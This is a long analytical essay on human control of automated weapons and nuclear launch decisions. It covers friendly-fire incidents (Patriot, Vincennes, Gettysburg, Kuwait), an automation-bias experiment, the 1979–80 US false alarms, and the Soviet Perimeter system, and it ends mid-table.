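Suppose Patriot is about to fire at 100 targets, of which 95 are missiles and five are friendly aircraft. A crew that never intervenes shoots down all five friendly aircraft, as an unsupervised machine would. A crew that stops one shot in five at random saves one aircraft on average but lets 19 missiles through. A crew that recognises four of the five aircraft and wrongly stops only two shots at missiles does much better than either. To do this, the crew needs some knowledge the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are due to fly or which kinds of track the system tends to get wrong.

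The claim is partly persuasive, but a poorly trained crew isn't always the same as no crew. The F/A-18 was safe while the launchers were on standby, until a person who had forgotten or never knew the consequences gave the order that released the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire if the crew does nothing, so it becomes automatic in practice only when the crew approves whatever the screen recommends.

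Hawley also doubts that better training would be enough. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, and he came to think it unreasonable to ask this of them. The longer a system works well, the less closely its operators check it, and their skills fade from disuse. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons for years but never clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, having a person sitting at the console satisfied the rule.

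Hawley would keep automatic modes. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators could be overwhelmed if they insist on approving each shot, and too much distrust of the system could lead them to stop it from intercepting the missiles. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has long allowed supervised systems of this kind. Hawley wants the Army to choose the mode to suit the threat and let crews learn through experience where the system fails.

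### When people misread the machine: USS Vincennes

Patriot's crews believed a machine that was wrong, but the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a fatal mistake even though the data from its Aegis system were right. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. They write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgment.

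The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Members of the crew reported a descending F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. They seem to have misread or misremembered the data rather than rejected it, and then interpreted each new report to fit the attack they expected. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. He and his crew also knew what had happened to the Stark in the same waters the year before.

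The two disasters give a captain reasons both to fire sooner and to wait longer. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is about to attack. If holding fire against an attacker would lose *A* lives, and firing at an innocent aircraft would lose *B*, then firing loses fewer lives on average only when *p* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*). With 37 lives at risk on the ship and two in a friendly jet, the threshold is about 5%. With 290 people in an airliner, it is about 89%. This calculation leaves out a great deal, including the chance that the shot misses, but it shows why one fixed rule for firing can't suit both a war zone empty of civilians and a busy air route. Even if a computer had the right data on height and identification code, somebody would still have to set the threshold sensibly.

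An automatic system would not have mistaken the airliner's climb for a descent, as the Vincennes' crew did. But if its rules had been broad enough to protect the Stark from an aircraft that had not yet fired, it might still have shot down the airliner.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s on 22 December 2024. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

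The Gettysburg's crew believed the jets were anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, who had fired dozens of them at the Navy in recent months. Several safeguards had failed at once. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio was faulty, and the people on watch did not know. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had limited its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead, which could have given the crew more time, was having trouble with its radar. People on the Gettysburg thought all the carrier's aircraft had already landed.

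Some of the first signs of the mistake came from a military lawyer with the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on what others had taken for a missile, and from a voice on the radio saying, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The second shot came about a minute after the first, so a prompt order might not have prevented it, but the delay left other aircraft at risk.

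Investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, a reliance that resembles the trust that worried General Vane. They put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They judged that the crew's information, taken as a whole, pointed against firing. The U.S. Navy summary of the findings also mentions a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the ship did not speak up strongly enough.

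The captain decided to fire, so he was in the loop in the ordinary sense. But he relied on a picture produced partly by faulty equipment, and his team could not correct it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not taken part in planning that day's air strikes. More practice with the group might have given the crew the outside knowledge that a supervisor needs.

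The Navy relieved the captain about a month later. It found that the fault in identifying friendly aircraft affected other ships. It spent over $55 million correcting Aegis software and began 15 training initiatives. By then, more than 30 of its warships had taken part in sustained combat, so crews and machines had together made many decisions that did not end in fratricide.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

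Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. Many readers took this to mean missiles fired from the ground, and Patriot's history made it easy to suspect automation.

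A day later, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Rogoway (2026), the editor of the defence news site TWZ, could not independently confirm this but thought it fitted the evidence, because the crews' survival and the visible damage to one aircraft suggested small air-to-air missiles. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the American pilots would have had no warning of the launch.

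By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) presented the Kuwaiti pilot's role as fact. The official account seems less settled. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, listed the three jets as lost to "friendly fire over Kuwait" without naming who fired.

If the press accounts are right, automatic firing had little to do with the fratricide that involved the most aircraft of the three episodes. A pilot hurrying to stop drones apparently chose the wrong target three times. Something similar may have happened near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot had to eject after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that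 the incident followed several drone and missile attacks and that a full investigation was continuing.

These cases make it hard to blame fratricide mainly on automatic modes. But the cases don't show that automation is safer, because nobody has published how many times people and automatic systems correctly held fire in comparable conditions. In each case, a friendly aircraft flew near defenders who expected an attack and couldn't reliably tell friend from foe.

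### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people accept bad advice from a machine, whereas accidents can't, because cases where people reject the advice are rarely investigated. In a well-known 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without it, and some followed its wrong instructions although reliable instruments contradicted them. Researchers call these errors of omission and commission, respectively.

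Kahn and colleagues looked for errors of commission among 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. In an online survey in May 2025, the cadets decided whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured.

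In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves.

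| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows measure the same behaviour. The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, so dividing by all rounds makes following it when it was wrong look about half as common. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it nearly one time in five and the cadets about one time in twelve.

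Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were just as reluctant as the public to accept good advice. That figure is harder to trust because it seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. The number of rounds it covers is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

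Cadets showed less automation bias than the public, which is encouraging, but their training may not be the reason. The public did barely better than chance when practising the task, and people who can't work out the answer have more reason to take advice. However, the difference persisted when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets were also volunteers, who received a small amount of course credit, and they answered three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar.

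Nobody in the experiment sat at a console through a quiet night, feared for their life or had a commander who expected a quick shot. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, such as failing to notice a problem the machine hasn't flagged, so it provides little evidence about Vane's 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom.

Cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and for a human analyst. They did so 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But the Army had told its Patriot crews to trust the system without question while its own test reports recorded the system's mistakes, so even operators as discerning as these cadets could have gone wrong by believing what they were told.

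## Why did launch on warning survive its false alarms?

An enemy's missiles can destroy a missile in its silo about half an hour after they take off, and the silo's owner has no reliable way to shoot down a large attack. The owner can launch on warning, before the attack arrives, or wait and risk losing the missile. A ship's crew that fires by mistake may bring down one aircraft, but a president who does so would start a nuclear war, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

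The United States added a launch-on-warning option to its war plan in October 1979. Over the next nine months its warning system produced a series of false alarms, and a White House official who had followed some of them by telephone called for removing the option. It survived mainly because its defenders thought Soviet leaders would be less likely to attack if they couldn't rule out an American launch on warning.

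### Why silos set a deadline

In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought hardened silos made early warning less important. A witness recalled him telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack. The account appears in a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington.

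Missiles that carried several warheads, each of which could be aimed at a different target, made the silos harder to protect. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo can destroy three silos with one six-warhead missile, so striking first gives an advantage even if both sides start with the same number of missiles. By 1971 American agencies broadly agreed that the Soviet Union could acquire this ability and disagreed mostly about when.

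Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the American arms-control delegation, saw three options in 1970. The United States could develop a first-strike force of its own, launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he also thought the country might be forced into it. The submarines could already retaliate after every silo was lost, so the deadline to launch before an attack landed applied only to the land-based missiles.

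### How many minutes does a president have?

The table combines figures from American records of the 1960s and 1970s for an attack by land-based Soviet missiles.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
| About 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| About 23 | Last moment for the president's order |
| About 30 | Warheads land |

The 23-minute limit comes from a 1975 study by RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

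A president willing to act on satellite data alone could therefore have almost 20 minutes. One who waited for the radars would have about eight, and officers would need some of that time to assess the data and reach him. This probably explains why estimates differ so much. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, gives the president perhaps 10 minutes, while Robert Gates, a White House aide in 1979 who later became defense secretary, put it at three to seven.

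The time needed to carry out the order was also in dispute. McDonnell Douglas, a defence contractor, calculated in the 1970s that launch crews needed 11 minutes, plus four more to transmit and decode the command. On those figures, a president would have had to give the order as soon as the radars detected anything. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, disagreed, saying that launching took three minutes at most.

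Submarines near the coast could attack much faster, leaving three to seven minutes of warning. Their missiles could hit Washington and the command posts that would relay a launch order, though they were not yet accurate enough to destroy silos. In 1981 Pentagon analysts examined an attack that would reach those command posts three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. They found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order. Launch on warning might therefore fail against a submarine attack, which gave a president the most reason to hurry.

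### The alarms of autumn 1979

The new option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979. Two days later, at four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A West Coast radar had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

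No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The first radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening to the call and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have put the president on the line at once, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

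On 9 November, the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, showed a much larger attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A test simulation had entered the display. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the episode to Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The radars had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches.

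Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a later summary by the National Security Archive, in which 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway".

Accounts also differ on which forces reacted. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had been ordered to do so. Brown's version seems more reliable because he gave it in a top-secret report to the president within two weeks of the event, although he had reason to sound reassuring.

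Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had somehow entered the live system, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money.

### The failed chip

On 28 May 1980, displays at two command posts showed thousands of incoming missiles for about six seconds, and nobody acted. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

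The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, and the president's command aircraft taxied into position near Washington. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

Carter asked what had set off the displays, and Brzezinski (1980) replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that nobody knew yet. To find out, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. The fault returned on 6 June, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

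Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that NORAD's staff saw no attack because their display received its data by another route. They also could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else. Some doubt remained about the cause. Brown later reported that the chip did not fail again when tested, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, notes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that stray twos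 don't explain displays of six or 9,000 missiles.

Officers recognised the error because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, lists these signs (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

In November and June the sensors were working. The errors arose in the computers that combined their data or passed it on, so a false attack could look complete without any sensor failing. McDonnell Douglas had called the chance that two different kinds of sensor would give matching false alarms "infinitesimal". That may have been right, but the estimate did not cover errors in the computers. Officers could check what the computers showed because some of the sensors had direct lines to the command posts.

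### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

Gates recounted a story that Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

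In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Wright, Kimball and Podvig all place it on 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm came in the middle of the night in Washington, while press reports put the November one in mid-morning. The 200 and 2,020 missiles displayed in June also add up to about the number Brzezinski remembered. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which matches November, so the story may mix the two events.

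If the call came in June, Brzezinski may have been preparing to wake the president over an attack that NORAD had already dismissed. According to its own chronology, NORAD reported "all clear" three minutes after the first false display, and at 2:40 it again judged the information false. Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer summoned more senior people to a Threat Assessment Conference, the last step before a conference that includes the president.

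### Did the human safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machines' errors. They noted that the duty officer called the June conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Brown also trusted the people, though he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and had weakened his confidence in the computers.

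Podvig is less impressed, because he sees no good reason for the June conference if everybody already thought the data were wrong. On 6 June SAC sounded its alarm again, although NORAD was known to be looking for the fault, and it kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had closed their conference. He thinks the officers were following checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any moment.

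Both assessments have merit because they concern different decisions. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, so a rule fixed in advance had largely replaced judgment for that step. An alert could be reversed, and bombers still on the ground when warheads landed would be lost. Launching missiles still required a decision by the president, though the pressure for speed had left less time to make it.

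The warning staff had plenty of practice at rejecting false signals. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, about two a week. Only four went as far as a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached the president's level. But frequent false alarms could make a real warning easier to dismiss, a danger that Brown raised with Carter.

A Soviet missile test during a false alarm could have made the error harder to spot. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If the tests came at random times, one would start during about one in 300 half-hour false alarms. The satellites would then have detected a real launch while the computers showed an attack. In a political crisis, officers might also have needed more evidence before they dismissed a warning.

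The June alarms did lead to changes. NORAD stopped using the attack format for its test message and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also restricted the movement of forces in response to computer-generated threat data. These measures made a false alarm less likely to spread, but they didn't give a president more time.

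### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the report false. He later explained that people don't start a war "with only five missiles".

The alarm and Petrov's disbelief in it are well documented, but it is less clear how much depended on him. Kimball writes that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In other accounts, including some of Petrov's own, he telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. Podvig also considers the popular story too simple. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him would probably have looked for confirmation from radars. His judgment removed one source of pressure on them, but nobody can show that a different report would have led to war.

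On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a large research rocket, launched from Norway, that resembled the opening of an American attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said afterwards that he had activated his nuclear command system. The evidence for his role comes largely from his own account, and specialists disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the warning.

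### Why officials kept the option

Defenders of launch on warning argued mainly that it could deter a Soviet planner even if he thought the Americans would probably wait for his warheads to land before launching. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in five that they will launch earlier. If he would gain 1 unit by catching the missiles in their silos and lose 10 by failing, his average result from attacking is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, so he does better not to attack.

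On this reasoning, the United States only had to be able to launch early and not promise that it wouldn't. As a scientist advising on arms control in 1970, Brown argued that this capability would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". As defense secretary, he supported adding the option to the war plan. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, saw some advantage in appearing irrational to the Soviets on this point.

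Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, NSDD-13, kept the ambiguity. It said the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but must leave Soviet planners strongly uncertain about what it would do. Bombers, which could turn back, were to be ready to take off on warning. The National Security Archive reads the directive as leaving the existing launch-on-warning option in the war plan.

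American officials also had signs that the Soviet Union was preparing to launch quickly. At arms talks in 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch their missiles from silos before an enemy's strike landed. When his American counterpart asked whether anyone should fire on the "possibly fallible" signals of such systems, a Soviet general complained to an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer. Later in the decade, American intelligence reported that up to 70% of Soviet land-based missiles could launch within about three minutes. But Soviet speed was only part of the American case for launch on warning, because American silos would have been vulnerable even if every Soviet missile had taken hours to prepare.

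### What the critics replied

Odom wanted to eliminate the option to launch on warning. In the autumn of 1979, shortly before the November alarm, he wrote to Brzezinski that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack. He also thought the plan made little military sense, because its targets were largely Soviet silos that would already be empty, and the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

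Odom tried again after the June alarms. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which assumed a short war and could not be reversed once begun. He wanted forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond "at a time of our choosing".

Pentagon analysts had reached a similar view in 1978. They accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence, but doubted its value if deterrence failed. They wrote that a president might be able to decide within a few minutes, but as a matter of policy "shouldn't" have to. Any successor would also need to understand the warning system and be ready to take over at once if communications with the president failed.

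Because real attacks are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that almost every alarm is false. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst estimated that the new warning satellites might produce one false alarm a year. If the chance of a surprise attack in any year were one in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, and a president would need very strong further evidence before acting on an alarm.

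*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis, describes the choice as a trade-off between ignoring a real attack and responding to a false alarm, where reducing the chance of one error raises the chance of the other. That is true for a given amount of evidence, but a president who can wait may get better evidence and reduce both risks.

The critics' best argument is therefore about the forces that would survive an attack. Kimball argues that enough American and Russian weapons could survive even a massive attack to devastate the attacker. In the planner's calculation above, the attacker would then lose heavily whether or not the silos were empty, so an early launch adds little deterrence. The defenders could answer that a little extra deterrence is worth having against so terrible a war, but it came with a risk of accidental war that nobody could measure.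 Some of that risk remains even under a president who never intends to launch on warning, if the forces and procedures are ready for it.

Later presidents shared some of these doubts. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither took the missiles off alert. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

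### The American, Russian and Chinese postures

The United States still had about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos in 2025, ready to launch within minutes of an order. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon said the country could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so, which is close to Reagan's wording.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows but does not require the president to use nuclear weapons on reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. Specialists disagree about how long Moscow has taken this approach. Blair thought launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved, whereas Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union never adopted it.

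A nuclear power can go a long time without a quick-launch option even when its rivals have one. China did so for decades, relying on a small force that would retaliate after absorbing an attack. It is now moving towards what the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. It also said that Chinese satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and warn a command centre within three or four minutes.

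China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a false warning would break that promise, though launching on a correct one arguably would not. If Chinese missiles need about as long as Minutemen did to get clear of their silos, an attack that takes 30 minutes to arrive would leave China's leaders less than 20 minutes to judge whether the warning is correct.

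## What has kept people in the nuclear launch decision?

As far as outsiders can tell, no nuclear-armed state has let a machine decide whether to launch. Computers process warnings and transmit orders, but people have kept the launch decision, even when they might have only minutes to make it. This is the best evidence against the claim that speed always forces people out of decisions. The Soviet Union came closest to an exception with Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand.

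### How Perimeter works

The historian David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that by the late 1970s Soviet leaders had begun to fear "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could respond. Thousands of missiles might survive such an attack with nobody left to order their launch. Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, provided another way to order a launch.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a launch order would reach the forces. In peacetime the forces physically can't carry out a launch order. If leaders suspect an attack, they can send a "preliminary command", which connects the system but doesn't launch anything. The command also allows a reserve command post to order a launch later if nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory and the post has lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff,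 the top military command.

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) adds details from people who worked on Perimeter, chiefly Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel. If sensors detect explosions but the line to the General Staff still works, the system waits between 15 minutes and an hour, then shuts down if it finds no further signs of attack. If the line is dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

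The bunker would launch a few rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. During their flight of about half an hour, the rockets would send launch orders to the surviving missiles, bypassing the local crews.

In this account, machines detect the explosions, check the communication lines and relay the order, while people switch the system on and decide whether to fire. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the relay on 13 November 1984, in which a command rocket fired from southern Russia triggered the launch of a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. American intelligence tracked both. The relay worked, but the test doesn't show whether a person or a sensor would have launched the command rocket in a war.

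### Documents and memories

The most direct documentary evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. He complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the adversary. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the paper. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained if Perimeter had already been fully automatic, although the paper can't rule out a later change.

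Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts when Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected their testimony for the Pentagon.

| Witness | Former post | What he said about an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Andrian Danilevich | War planner on the General Staff | The leadership considered it and rejected it |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | It existed, but was to be switched on only in a crisis |
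| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | He designed it, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |

According to Surikov, the chief of the General Staff rejected the design on Korobushin's advice. But Korobushin had told the same researchers months earlier that the system existed. Danilevich was also inconsistent. He first described a rocket that would launch after seismic sensors registered a massive strike, then said that the idea had been rejected. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the researchers recognised the limits of such interviews, including selective memory.

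The Soviet Union may have built the sensors and the rockets but kept officers between them. That would explain much of this evidence, since a witness who knew the equipment could easily have remembered the whole system as automatic. Sources still disagree about whether those officers could refuse to launch. Blair wrote that a small team had only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", whereas Hoffman called the officers a human firewall. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the command system never operated automatically and that somebody would still have had to assess the situation, but he says nobody knows how much freedom the reserve post's operators had.

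### Why they turned down full automation

In his interview, published by the National Security Archive, Danilevich gave two reasons against an automatic system. It was "very dangerous" because it could start a nuclear war by accident. It was also unnecessary, since the Soviet Union could put part of its force on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy could hardly destroy. Soviet planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage.

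Soviet engineers also sped up the steps around the decision. Korobushin told the researchers, in an interview also held in the National Security Archive, that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. Radars would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed, so leaders could spend more than 10 of those minutes deciding. Danilevich said that faster missiles and better warning left time to gather several decision makers instead of relying on one. Automation gave people time here, which it couldn't have done on a stock exchange, where rivals would have used the same seconds to get ahead.

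The Soviet choice is strong evidence against the claim because these officials believed the United States was automating too. Danilevich said the Americans had built a similar system first, until his interviewer pointed out that someone had to press a button to launch American rockets. Korobushin thought American command aircraft could activate launch orders with a recording of the president's voice. If Danilevich and Surikov are right, the Soviet leadership copied what it thought the Americans had but kept people in the launch decision.

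### Why a sure second strike buys time

Perimeter may also have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait. Yarynich and another veteran of the Soviet programme, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side, or in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who saw an alarm could switch it on and wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate if the attack was real.

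Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, and *q* the probability that the country could still retaliate if its leader waited. Launching early helps only if the alarm is real and waiting would have left the country unable to retaliate, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). Launching early starts a war by mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If the leader considers these two outcomes equally bad, an assumption that favors launching early, then launching early makes sense only if *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *q*).

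| Chance of still being able to retaliate after waiting | How sure the leader must be before launching early |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

If a country is certain it can retaliate after an attack, no alarm justifies an early launch. A second-strike force therefore removes much of the advantage of launching quickly, but only if orders can reach it. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had tested Soviet missiles, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after an all-out attack, largely because its communications were weak. The Soviet command system Perimeter was meant to correct that weakness.

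It's uncertain how much Perimeter calmed anyone. The explanation comes from people who had worked in the Soviet programme, speaking more than 20 years later, and nobody has described an occasion when a Soviet leader waited because of it. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but couldn't discourage an American attack. Hoffman considered the secrecy a mistake. Perimeter also created a risk that, once leaders had switched it on, an accidental explosion and a broken communications line could leave the decision to a few officers underground.

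Submarines give the same reassurance with less machinery. Britain has relied on them alone since the late 1990s. One submarine is always at sea, and after a defence review in 1998 its missiles normally needed several days' notice to fire. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This decision is also made in advance, but a person has to open the letter and act on it, and nothing requires them to do so within minutes. France gave up its silo-based missiles in 1996 and kept its submarines and aircraft. Both countries accepted a slower response while Russia and the United States kept missiles ready to launch at once. Neither has suffered a nuclear attack, but that doesn't prove the slower response was safe, since both are also allies of the United States.

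The United States has more missile submarines than either, yet still keeps its option to launch silo-based missiles on warning. Submarines allow a president to wait but don't require it, and they offer less protection if an enemy can find them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent searcher. The paper adds that even unfounded fears of this kind could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

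### What the other safeguards prevent

Most other nuclear safeguards prevent a launch that nobody authorised, or one based on a mistake. Few of them give leaders more time.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Does it buy time? |
|---|---|---|
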